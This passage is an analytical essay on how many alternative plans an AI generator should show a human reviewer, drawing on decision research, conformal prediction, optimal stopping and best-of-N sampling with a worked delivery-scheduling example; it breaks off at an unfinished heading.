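Managers often consider only one plan, even for important decisions. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) studied 356 decisions in medium to large organizations in the United States and Canada, including decisions about new products, equipment and mergers. Managers developed more than one option in less than a fifth of them. Those decisions had a success rate of 70%, compared with 56% for the rest.

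Considering only one option can waste years of work. An air conditioner maker agreed to develop a part for another firm's solar heat pump and spent eight years on it without finding a suitable material. The chief executive never looked for another way to provide energy-efficient heating and cooling.

Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organization put it into practice and was still using it two years later. This is a weak measure of value, since a poor merger counts as a success if it lasts two years. The managers who developed several options may also have had more time or fewer political constraints. Comparing decisions that had one option with those that had several can't show whether five options would be better than two.

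*How to make better decisions* reports a larger difference, from a study in which leaders at a medium-size technology firm looked back on decisions from ten years earlier. Decisions that turned out really well were six times as common when the leaders had considered two alternatives instead of one. The study is probably Gemunden and Hauschildt (1985), *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions*. The leaders were judging their own firm's decisions, and they may have remembered a decision more kindly if they had weighed it carefully.

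Both results support showing at least two plans when the stakes are high. They are no evidence for 20.

### Official rules on alternatives

In the US Army's military decision-making process, a staff prepares several courses of action for a commander. Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* explains that the full process compares them to find the best one, and that commanders may shorten it when time is limited. For urgent decisions, the Army has a faster method, which The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* describes as a search for "a timely and effective solution" that skips the comparison of courses of action. Lives may depend on either kind of decision, so the time available, rather than the stakes, determines whether the commander sees alternatives.

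A staff can pad its list with weak alternatives, just as a generator can. Lance Brender, a retired major who taught the process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) that staffs are used to producing the course of action they were told to produce, "with two throwaways". The commander sees three plans, but k is effectively 1 because only one of them is a serious option.

US environmental law also sets no number. The National Environmental Policy Act, as amended in 2023, requires federal agencies to consider a "reasonable range" of feasible alternatives to a major project and to analyse the harm that not going ahead could cause. A delivery firm could do something similar by including its current schedule on every list, so that the manager can see what rejecting all the new plans would mean.

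## Whether k should follow the spread of the candidates

A rule requiring a "reasonable range" of alternatives doesn't specify how they should differ. Their spread can mean differences in value, differences in kind, or *preference uncertainty*, which is the generator's uncertainty about which plan the manager would prefer. Each has a different effect on k.

Suppose one of two managers will review tonight's plans, and the generator doesn't know which. Each is equally likely.

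| Plan | Worth to a manager who cares about emissions | Worth to a manager who cares about cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vans at night | $98,000 | $90,000 | $94,000 |
| Diesel trucks by day | $90,000 | $98,000 | $94,000 |

The average scores are equal, so a generator that measured spread by its own scores would find no spread. But showing one plan gives the firm $94,000 on average, and showing both gives it $98,000, because whichever manager is on duty will pick the plan that suits them. The second plan adds $4,000 and costs $300 to review. If the generator knew which manager was on duty, one plan would be enough, even though the plans would differ in kind just as much. Spread in kind therefore matters for k only when it leads to differences in value that the generator can't predict.

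### When a second plan is worth showing

Let g be the generator's estimate of how much more its top plan is worth to the manager than its runner-up, and let u be the standard deviation of the error in that estimate. If the manager can tell which of the two is better, showing the runner-up adds, on average,

u φ(g/u) − g Φ(−g/u)

where φ and Φ are the height of the bell curve and the chance of falling below a given point, as before. This is the average amount by which the runner-up beats the top plan, counting zero when it doesn't.

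| Expected lead of the top plan (g) | Gain from the runner-up, u = $500 | Gain from the runner-up, u = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $199 | $1,995 |
| $1,000 | $4 | $1,534 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $417 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $42 |

With no expected lead and an uncertainty of $500, the plans are worth nearly the same. Showing only one costs the firm $199 on average, less than the $300 cost of reviewing another. A reviewer can also struggle to choose between two such plans (see "Showing options in stages instead of fixing k"). With an expected lead of $10,000, one plan is also enough, because the top plan is almost certainly better. The runner-up is worth reviewing only when the plans may differ by a lot and the generator can't reliably predict which is better.

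The best-of-k table extends this to longer lists, for plans that the generator draws at random because it can't rank them. At $300 per review, the best k is:

| Standard deviation of value | Best k | Gain from the last plan shown | Gain from one more | Net gain over showing one plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 | – | $282 | $0 |
| $1,000 | 2 | $564 | $282 | $264 |
| $2,000 | 4 | $366 | $267 | $1,159 |
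| $5,000 | 9 | $307 | $269 | $5,025 |
| $10,000 | 16 | $301 | $280 | $13,160 |

These numbers assume the manager always finds the best plan shown. If the manager's errors are as large as the real differences between plans, each gain shrinks by 29%, and the best k at a standard deviation of $5,000 falls from nine to seven. The best k also falls if the generator's scores explain part of the differences, since only the unexplained part counts toward the spread.

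This calculation doesn't include the stakes, so a choice worth $10 million needs only one plan if the candidates' values have a standard deviation of $500. In the earlier formula, k rose with the stakes because the formula assumed that the regret from showing a single plan was a fixed share of V. That assumption is reasonable when the differences between plans grow with the size of the decision, but a firm can check whether they do by looking at the pool of candidates.

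### Long tails

Very good plans are rare in a bell curve. In some pools, most candidates are slightly below average and a few are far above it, so the distribution has a long upper tail. The next table compares three distributions that all have a standard deviation of $5,000.

| Distribution of values | Added by the second plan | Added by the tenth plan | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | $2,821 | $269 | 9 |
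| Exponential | $2,500 | $500 | 16 |
| Power law (Pareto, exponent 3) | $1,732 | $568 | 25 |

With a long tail, the second plan adds less, because two draws will probably both miss the few outstanding candidates. Later plans add more, because even the tenth draw may be far better than the first nine. With a standard deviation of $1,000, the tail hardly matters, and the best values of k are 2, 3 and 2.

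Delivery plans probably don't have a very long tail, since every plan has to cover the same roads, but research ideas may well have one. When the pool has a long tail, a firm that estimates the standard deviation from a dozen past candidates has probably seen none of the outstanding ones, so it will tend to underestimate the spread and set k too low.

### Near-duplicates

The calculation also assumes that each plan shown is an independent draw. Suppose the whole pool has a standard deviation of $5,000, but plans built from the same base plan differ by only $1,000. If the reviewer gets nine versions of one base plan, seven of them aren't worth reviewing. The plans shown should come from different bases instead.

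Language models repeat themselves often enough for this to matter. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) had AI models look for weaknesses in research papers and compared the results with issues human reviewers had raised. On ten papers with 178 such issues, they collected 512 concerns per paper in two ways. In one, they sampled independently. In the other, they rejected any concern that repeated an earlier one, gave the model a list of concerns to avoid, and kept asking until they had 512.

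| | Independent sampling | Removing duplicates and refilling |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers' issues found | 80 of 178 | 140 of 178 |
| Share of concerns that matched an issue | 24.7% | 20.4% |
| Requests to the model | 525 | 1,905 |
| Tokens (pieces of text) processed | 18.7 million | 96.6 million |

Of the 5,120 concerns from independent sampling, only 656 (12.8%) were semantically unique, so the 512 concerns for each paper included about 66 different ones. The method that removed duplicates found 60 more issues, even though a smaller share of its concerns matched an issue. The two methods also differed in other settings, so deduplication may not explain the whole increase.

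Using a second model is another way to get different candidates. On 93 papers, 32 concerns from one model covered 38.7% of the issues, 32 from another covered 42.3%, and the two lists together covered 53.5%. Part of that gain comes from having 64 concerns instead of 32.

The human author still needs a short list. Parsa and Rezaei found that 32 concerns, chosen with knowledge of the human reviews, covered 79.3% of the issues, weighted by seriousness. The full pool of 256 covered no more. AI selectors that saw only the paper reached 40% to 44%. Grouping similar concerns lost little coverage, but picking one from each group lost a lot. In about half of the groups that contained a real issue, only one concern expressed it well enough to count as a match. The delivery firm could have the same problem if two plans look the same but only one leaves time for drivers' rest breaks.

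### Counting the options that really differ

To see how varied a pool is, a firm can sort it into groups and count them in a way that gives less weight to the small ones. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, groups a model's answers with a simple procedure that would also work for plans:

1. Take the first plan and put every plan that is similar enough into its group.
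2. Take the first plan that is left over and do the same, until every plan has a group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of all plans in group i.

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options. If 200 plans fall into groups of 140, 40 and 20, the effective number is 2.2. Four equal groups would give 4, and 200 copies of one plan would give 1.

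The effective number reflects how often the generator produces each kind of plan, so it is not itself the right k. The group of 20 adds little to it but may contain the plan the manager would choose. The generator should therefore consider at least one plan from every group, then keep those whose expected gain exceeds $300.

The count also depends on how similarity is judged. When Parsa and Rezaei used two AI models to match concerns with human issues, one found 660 matches among 45,568 pairs and the other found eight. A firm should check some groupings by hand.

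Grouping can also help explain why the candidates differ. Azizi has a model reword a question in several ways and answer each version several times. If the answers differ mainly between versions, the question was ambiguous. A question about South Africa's capital, for example, has three correct answers, because each branch of government has its own capital. If the answers differ within a version, the model probably doesn't know the answer.

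A delivery firm could ask for the cheapest acceptable plan, the fastest and the least polluting, several times each. If the plans differ mainly between these three kinds of request, the manager could choose by stating a priority, which may take less time than reviewing another plan. If they differ mainly when the same request is repeated, better traffic data might help more.

### Gupta's subset selection

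Statisticians have long studied how to let the data determine the length of a list. In 1965, Shanti Gupta published a procedure for keeping a group of candidates that very probably contains the best one. Gupta and Panchapakesan (1971), in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures*, give varieties of wheat and contenders for an award as examples of candidates. For delivery plans, it would work as follows:

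1. Simulate every plan on the same number of days and average the results, so that all the estimates are equally precise.
2. Choose the probability P* with which the list must contain the best plan, such as 95%.
3. Calculate a margin d from P*, the number of plans and the standard error of the estimates.
4. Keep every plan whose estimate is within d of the highest.

If the standard error is $1,000 and P* is 95%, the margin is about $2,300 for two plans, $3,400 for ten and $4,500 for 200. The margin grows because, with more plans, a lucky estimate is more likely to have overtaken the best plan's. Simulating four times as many days halves the margin.

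The guarantee holds whatever the true values are, as long as the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have a known size. The guarantee doesn't limit the length of the list. Gupta and Panchapakesan report that the expected length is greatest when all the candidates are equally good, and is then P* times the number of candidates. If the 200 plans were all worth the same, any one of them would do, but the procedure would keep 190 on average, and reviewing those would cost $57,000.

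Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson (2020), in *Revisiting Subset Selection*, describe a Bayesian version that calculates each candidate's probability of being the best, then lists candidates from most to least probable until their probabilities total more than 95%. This gives the shortest list with a 95% chance of containing the best candidate, but the list is still long when candidates are equal. They also see an advantage in having several survivors, because the decision-maker can choose among them on grounds that the simulation left out. The delivery manager could pick the plan that drivers are most likely to accept.

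A small change to the goal avoids most of the problem with ties. In *Restricted Subset Selection Procedures for Simulation*, the list must contain, with probability P*, a candidate within a chosen distance of the best, and it may never exceed a chosen length. A firm that set the distance at $300 would no longer need to run extra simulations to separate plans that differ by less than the cost of a review. However, simulation cannot measure how much the manager cares about emissions.

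### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, sets the length of a list from a model's past performance. It works with any model that scores the possible answers. In the common "split" version, the steps are:

1. Collect past cases with known right answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
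3. Sort these numbers. For n cases and a tolerated error rate α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In a new case, show every answer whose own number is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 past cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest number. If it is 0.85, the generator shows every plan it gives at least a 15% chance of being the right one. One week it may give a single plan 80%, so k = 1. Another week it may give four plans 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%, so k = 4. This simple version shows nothing if no plan reaches 15%. Other versions add plans from most to least likely until their combined probability is high enough.

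The guarantee holds because, if the new case is like the past ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This doesn't require a bell curve, and it is true even if the model's probabilities are wrong, although poor probabilities make the lists longer.

The 90% is an average over cases and over possible sets of past data. Lists for rural routes might contain the best plan 70% of the time and lists for city routes 95%. Even the overall rate will vary by about three percentage points if the firm has only 99 past cases. When a list misses the best plan, the guarantee doesn't limit the loss, which might be $100 or $50,000. The firm still has to choose α, and the method doesn't help it weigh α against the cost of reviewing.

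The delivery firm would also struggle to get the data that conformal prediction needs. Someone would have had to review all 200 plans to know which one the manager would have preferred. Past choices from lists of three show only which of the three was best. Conformal prediction is easier to use for tasks like medical diagnosis, where the right answer often becomes known later.

A reviewer with a fixed amount of time can instead fix the size of the set and let the coverage level adapt to the data, as *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) does. A manager with time for four plans would get four, and the error rate would depend on the case.

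### Lists of language-model answers

A language model can produce endlessly many answers, so it can't score them all. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the list one sample at a time. Its method rejects answers that the model gives too low a probability or that are too similar to one already on the list, and stops when a confidence score for the whole list is high enough. It sets all three thresholds using past cases.

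If each sample independently had a 60% chance of being acceptable, three samples would be enough for a 90% chance of at least one acceptable answer. At 30%, it would take seven. Quach and colleagues can't observe these chances, so they use scores based on the model's own probabilities. On trivia questions, their lists were on average less than half as long as those made by taking the same number of samples for every question. On X-ray reports and news summaries, which are longer, a fixed number gave lists of comparable length.

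The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability over the past data, such as 95%, the thresholds will ensure that at least a chosen share of future lists contain an acceptable answer. The other answers on a list may all be wrong, so a person still has to find the acceptable one. In one illustration, a model drafts three X-ray reports, and the first two mention conditions that the patient doesn't have.

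No threshold can help if none of the sampled answers is right. In Azizi's tests of 30 combinations of models and question sets, the lists contained the right answer 65% of the time on average. A simple classifier could partly predict from the question alone whether any sample would be right, and coverage was 74% on the questions it judged answerable. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) accounts for this limit by giving a guarantee only when the user's tolerated error rate is above a minimum level. Below that level, raising k is no substitute for generating better candidates.

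### A trial of adaptive lists

The best evidence that a varying k helps people comes from a preregistered randomized trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 450 participants had to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, or say what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set of varying size. The researchers calibrated both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

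| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average length of the adaptive list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Adaptive lists that contained the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Fixed lists of three that contained it | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Gain in human accuracy, adaptive over fixed, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

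People were more accurate with adaptive lists on all three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with adaptive lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. A less well-tuned version that averaged 2.77 options gave 56.9%.

Most of the benefit came from single-answer lists, which the model produced when it was confident. This supports showing one option when the generator is confident. We can't tell from the trial whether people also benefited from seeing the length vary, because the adaptive lists were also shorter on average. Lists of exactly two might have done nearly as well, though they would have missed the right answer more often.

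On emotions and names, people with either kind of list did worse than the model's top answer alone, which would have scored 67.2% on emotions. People were clearly faster with adaptive lists than with fixed ones only on names. The trial tested quick judgements with one right answer, so it is only indirect evidence about plans that take two hours each to review.

### Reviewers who use the list differently

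The value of a shorter list depends on the reviewer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert, who always recognizes the right answer if it is on the list, and a guesser, who picks from the list at random. Suppose a list of three contains the right answer 95% of the time and a list of two contains it 90% of the time. The expert is then right more often with three (95% versus 90%), but the guesser is right more often with two (45% versus 32%).

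Reviewers use candidate sets in different ways. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested people on easy and hard images, with sets that became much longer when the model was less certain about an image. Some participants said they decided on a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others used the set to narrow down the labels they considered.

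Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. A reviewer can use a calibrated probability to weigh an option, but a set doesn't show which of its members are more likely to be right. In their example, a person initially gives A, B and C chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then sees the set {B, C} with 95% coverage. Someone who divides the 95% in proportion to those beliefs gives B 63% and C 32%, while someone who treats all members of the set alike gives each 50%. A very cautious person would ignore the probabilities and choose the action with the least bad worst case. This is provably the best policy for using the set if that is the person's goal, but no single procedure is best for someone who wants the best average result.

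They also note that experts often have information that the model lacks. They cite an earlier experiment in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from within the set. That may work for images, but a delivery manager under the same rule couldn't reject a list whose plans all ignored a road closure.

For plans with estimated values, the generator can show each plan's chance of being the best and how much the manager would lose by choosing another. The firm can also rerun the regret calculation from "Combining the two curves to set k" for every new pool, and stop adding plans when the expected gain drops below $300. Then k rises when uncertainty about which plan is best could cost the firm money, but not when the plans are almost equally good. Unlike the conformal guarantee, this result depends on the accuracy of the generator's probabilities.

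### Wider sets and central choices

Showing people more varied options may not make their choices more varied. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. The varied sets ran from very plain to very busy designs, and the similar sets stayed close to the middle of that range. Participants picked one of the two central designs 56% of the time in the varied sets and 34% of the time in the similar ones. Random picks would have given 25%.

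Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an impression of the average of a set and are drawn to it. They acknowledge other explanations, including a dislike of extremes and a preference for compromises. People may also like moderately busy posters, in which case the very sparse or very busy ones were worse options and people lost nothing by ignoring them.

How the study counted choices also weakens the comparison. The similar sets contained four designs at the central position, but the study counted only two of them as central. If the other two were equally popular, people chose the centre 68% of the time in the similar sets, which is more than in the varied ones. The researchers made the posters by hand to control how much they varied, so AI-generated posters might give different results.

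A delivery firm can test for this bias by showing the same plan among close alternatives in some weeks and between two extremes in others. If the manager picks the plan much more often when it is between the extremes, the extreme plans are affecting the choice even though they are not realistic options. A generator that selects the list could then steer the manager towards a plan by placing it between two extremes.

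## Showing options in stages instead of fixing k

All the rules so far fix k before the manager reads anything. A generator can instead show one plan or a small batch and let the manager stop or ask for more. The final k then depends partly on luck, because a manager stops at k = 1 if the first plan is excellent but may read 15 if the first several are poor.

### Weitzman's rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the standard answer to when such a search should stop. A searcher, whom Weitzman calls Pandora, has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward and costing a known fee to open. She knows how likely each possible reward is in each box. She opens the boxes one at a time and can always go back to the best reward found so far.

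Each box has a *reservation value*, z. A searcher who already holds a reward of exactly z has nothing to gain or lose on average by opening that box. If there is no delay between opening a box and learning its contents, z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the fee, x is the reward and E means the average. In words, the average amount by which the box beats z equals the cost of looking. Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation values of all the boxes still closed. The calculation for each box ignores all the others, so 200 boxes need only 200 short calculations.

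It can be better to start with a box that has a lower average reward. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one year and will save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years and will save 240 with a probability of 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At 10% interest a year, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7, but the department does slightly better by starting with omega (56.3 against 55.9), because it doesn't need to pay for alpha if omega succeeds. Likewise, a reviewer may do better to read an unusual delivery plan with a small chance of being outstanding before a reliable one.

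### A worked example

Suppose each delivery plan is worth between $0 and $30,000 more than the firm's current schedule, with every value in that range equally likely. Reading a plan costs $300 and reveals its value.

If the manager has to fix k in advance, the best of k plans is on average k/(k + 1) of the way up the range. The net gain is therefore

30,000 × k/(k + 1) − 300k

The ninth plan adds $333 and the tenth adds $273, so the best fixed number is nine. It nets $27,000 − $2,700 = $24,300.

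If the manager reads one plan at a time, every plan has the same reservation value. The chance that a plan beats z is (30,000 − z)/30,000, and it then does so by (30,000 − z)/2 on average. Setting the product equal to the cost of reading gives

(30,000 − z)²/60,000 = 300

so z is about $25,757. About 14% of plans are worth more than that, which means the manager reads 7.1 plans on average. The plan that ends the search is worth $27,879 on average, and subtracting $2,121 for reading leaves $25,757. This is the same as z because a manager who held a plan worth exactly z would be indifferent between keeping it and searching afresh.

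| Method | Plans read, on average | Value of chosen plan | Review cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine plans, fixed in advance | 9 | $27,000 | $2,700 | $24,300 |
| One at a time, nine at most | 5.3 | $26,688 | $1,584 | $25,104 |
| One at a time, no limit | 7.1 | $27,879 | $2,121 | $25,757 |

Stopping when a plan is good enough gains $1,457 over always reading nine plans. About $580 of that comes from lower reading costs and $880 from choosing a better plan. A manager committed to nine plans reads all of them even if the second is worth $29,000, and stops after the ninth even if the best is worth only $20,000. A manager who stops when a plan is good enough reads five or fewer plans 53% of the time and more than nine 25% of the time. Limiting this manager to nine plans preserves just over half of the gain.

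The example assumes that the manager knows the range of values and judges each plan correctly. A manager who makes errors should compare the threshold with estimates corrected for the optimizer's curse, since otherwise an overrated plan will often end the search. Weitzman also lists what the model leaves out, including deadlines, looking at several boxes at once, abandoning a box halfway, and learning from one box about the others. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, so this last omission is less of a problem than it seems.

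### Asking for plans in batches

Reading plans one at a time is awkward if the reviewer has to wait after each request. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) adds a set-up cost for each batch of boxes. If the searcher can always draw new boxes of the same kinds, the best policy is to keep opening the same kind of batch until a reward passes a threshold.

The next table applies this to the delivery example. In the last column, every batch costs an extra $300 because the manager has to wait for the plans and then return to the decision.

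| Plans per batch | Net gain, no set-up cost | Net gain, $300 per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,757 | $24,000 |
| 3 | $25,539 | $24,806 |
| 4 | $25,422 | $24,831 |
| 5 | $25,298 | $24,793 |
| 9 | $24,736 | $24,376 |

Batches of three lose only $218 compared with single plans when requests are free, but gain $806 when each request costs $300. Batch sizes from three to five work about equally well.

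The choice of options in a batch matters too. Dughmi and colleagues give an example with a set-up cost of 10 and a fee of 1 per box. One box has a 10% chance of containing 100, and the other always contains 9. Opening either box alone loses money on average, but opening both together yields an average of 18.1 for a cost of 12, because the 9 is a fallback when the first box doesn't contain 100. However, finding the best batches among many different boxes is NP-hard.

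### Optimal stopping for language-model samples

Developers already use these rules to decide how many answers to sample from a language model. In the usual method, best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the top one, so k is 1. N is often 8, 16 or 32.

Nobody knows in advance how good the answers to a new question will be, so the program has to estimate the distribution of scores as it samples. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) estimates it from the better half of the scores so far and sets the threshold a little high so that the program doesn't stop too soon. On 200 prompts, with four language models and two scoring models, this method matched the quality of a fixed N with 15% to 35% fewer answers. The savings were largest when the quality target was strict.

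*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that scores follow a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. Its program starts with three answers and stops at no more than 32.

| Model, on mathematics problems | Accuracy with 32 answers | Accuracy with early stopping | Answers used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

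These savings are relative to a fixed 32, which may have been more than the problems needed. Comparing against a fixed number close to each average would be a harder test.

Both methods lose time if each answer has to wait for the one before. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, therefore allow only two batches. They convert each score to its percentile among all the answers the model might give to that question. Percentiles are always evenly spread, whatever the original distribution, so the arithmetic is the same as in the delivery example. If the best answer so far is at percentile u (written as a fraction), a further batch of N answers improves it on average by

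N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1)

If the delivery manager's best plan so far is worth $24,000 (u = 0.8), three more plans would add $1,572 on average and cost $900, so they are worth requesting. If the best plan is already worth $27,000, three more would add only $421 on average, less than the $900 cost.

The program requests a second batch if this improvement outweighs the computing cost and the expected wait. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took. In simulations where waiting was free, it matched the quality of a fixed 40 answers at 10% lower cost. Given the true percentiles, it would have saved 25%, and unlimited one-at-a-time sampling would have saved 49%. Most of the possible saving depends on knowing how good the remaining options are likely to be. A delivery manager who has seen three plans knows even less, so the generator should give its own estimate of what the next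 batch would add.

The same idea applies to choosing among models. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) uses reservation values to decide which models to query and when to stop.

### Why people stop too soon

De Lara and Dean (2024) prove in *Rational Choice Overload* that a larger set can't make someone who follows Weitzman's rule more likely to settle for a default option, provided that each option takes the same effort to inspect and the person knows how good the options tend to be. Someone who rejects the default in a small set has found something better there. A larger set that includes the same options still contains that better one, so the person will keep searching until they find it or another option that beats the default.

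The proof fails if any of three conditions changes. If each look takes more effort than the last, for example because the person is getting tired, they may give up before reaching a good option. The same can happen if they decide in advance how many options to look at. And if they don't know how good the options are, they may conclude from a few bad ones at the start that the rest are bad too.

To test these explanations, de Lara and Dean ran an online experiment with 621 people. Each option was an amount of money written as a sum in words, so finding its value took some effort. The default was always worth six points, or $3. Participants uncovered the other options one at a time in a fixed order and could stop at any time. In the main version, with 307 participants, all the values in a round came from either a good or a bad distribution, each equally likely. The lowest value was twice as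 likely under the bad distribution, so seeing it twice in a row should have lowered a participant's belief in the good one from 50% to 20%.

In rounds that contained something better than the default, participants still chose the default this often:

| Options, including the default | Chose the default | Never started searching | Stopped before finding a better option | Uncovered a better option but kept the default |
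|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| 11 | 38% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| 16 | 41% | 5% | 17% | 21% |
| 21 | 44% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

Half of the increase from two options to the larger sets came from people who started searching and stopped too soon, and only an eighth came from people who never started. People were more likely to keep the default when the first better option came later in the order or when the early values were low, though the effect of low early values was clear mainly after eight or more options. People also stopped sooner once they had seen something good, which they wouldn't have done if they had decided in advance how many options to look at.

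In the other version, 314 participants knew that all values came from a single distribution, so they could learn nothing about later values from early ones. The increase was smaller, as the learning explanation predicts, but only because people chose the default more often in the sets of two. The evidence for learning is therefore weaker than the evidence for stopping too soon.

The Alibaba field experiment found nearly the opposite pattern, since most of the shoppers it lost never started searching. But the delivery manager, like de Lara and Dean's participants, has to work through the decision. The larger danger is therefore that the manager reads two or three poor plans, concludes that the whole pool is poor and keeps the current schedule.

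### Not knowing where to start

Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, explain why someone might never start searching. Their searcher has no idea how likely each reward is and wants to minimize the largest possible regret. Regret is measured against someone with perfect hindsight, who would open only the cheapest box containing a prize, so it includes the cost of opening the wrong boxes.

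In the basic model, each box contains either a prize or nothing. However the person searches, the worst case has at most one prize. If a case has several prizes and we remove all but the one whose box is easiest to open, someone with perfect hindsight would do equally well, but the searcher may take longer to find a prize or miss it altogether. The person therefore has to guard against a single prize in the last box they would open.

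Suppose the prize is a plan worth $3,000 more than the current schedule, and reading any plan costs $300. With one plan on offer, reading it wastes $300 if it is bad, and ignoring it forgoes $2,700 if it is good. The person can limit the regret from both mistakes by reading it with a probability of 90%, which makes the average regret $270 either way. With n plans that look alike, the same balancing gives a probability of starting of

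2,700/(3,000 + 150(n − 1))

Someone who starts then reads the plans in random order until one is good or none are left.

| Plans on offer | Chance of starting, any pattern of prizes possible | Chance of starting, prizes independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 82% | 89% |
| 10 | 62% | 84% |
| 18 | 49% | 76% |
| 20 | 0% | 73% |

With 20 plans, finding the single good one takes 10.5 looks on average and costs $3,150, which is more than it is worth. The person therefore never starts, even if they are sure that a good plan exists. The last column assumes instead that each plan has the same unknown chance of being good, independently of the others. The decline is much more gradual in that version, so the sudden collapse depends on the assumption that only one plan can be good.

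Differences between plans can help by showing the person where to start. In the model, the person begins with the plans that take the least effort to read. They may search a large set more when the plans take more effort to read but clearly differ in how much than when they all take the same, smaller effort. Auster and Che conclude that online platforms should recommend a starting point or make some options easier to inspect. They did not test this on people, and a manager with past results to go by doesn't need to plan for the worst case. But a firm can easily label one of ten similar-looking plans "start here".

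### Designing a staged display

#### A small first batch

In the delivery example, a manager who sees plans in batches of three would stop after the first batch 38% of the time. If the generator's scores are informative, its best plans should come first, and the manager should lower the standard for accepting a plan as the search goes on because the remaining plans are worse.

Order matters more when options are shown in stages than in a fixed set. People already favour the top of a list, as they did with the email suggestions, and a poor first batch may stop them from asking for a second. The first batch can also anchor the manager's judgement of the rest, as a single extreme result did in the study of AI analyses, so it should include contrasting plans.

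Staging can also make the combined set worse, because the generator can't take back what it has shown. Suppose the booking site in the hotel example starts with the Intercontinental, its best single choice for worst-case regret. Adding a second hotel can then lower the worst-case ratio only to 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the best pair.

#### Summaries before details

A manager who can drop weak plans after a short look can consider more of them. Suppose the values of the plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $5,000. A ten-minute summary costs $25 to read and gives an estimate of a plan's value, with errors as large as the real differences between plans. The manager reads ten summaries, reviews the two most promising plans in full and picks the better one. This takes under six hours and costs $850. After subtracting that cost, the manager gains about $5,900 over an average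 plan. Reviewing nine random plans in full and picking the best takes 18 hours and gains about $4,700 after costs.

This works only if the summaries are accurate. If they leave out a weakness or make an odd but excellent plan sound bad, the manager will review the wrong two plans. The generator writes the summaries, so the firm should occasionally have someone review a plan the manager dropped.

#### A marked recommendation

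A recommendation gives the manager a starting point and may also raise their expectations. In experiments reported in *Choosing to search*, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025) found that a default option raised the standard people searched for, and that people who rejected the default were likely to find a higher-ranked option.

But the manager may accept the recommended plan without reading it. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) lets the searcher in Weitzman's problem take a box unopened, and finds that this can change both the best order and the best stopping point. Skipping the review can be reasonable. If the manager expects the recommended plan to beat the current schedule by $5,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000, reading it would prevent an average loss of only about $4. With a standard deviation of $5,000, reading it would prevent an average loss of $417,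 more than the $300 cost of the review.

These figures rely on the generator's estimate of its own uncertainty. If that estimate is too low, the manager will approve plans that needed a review. So marking a recommendation can bring the effective k back to 1, even with ten plans on the screen. A firm that wants a real human decision could hide the mark until the manager has read at least two plans, though the manager would then start without its guidance.

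#### An automated filter

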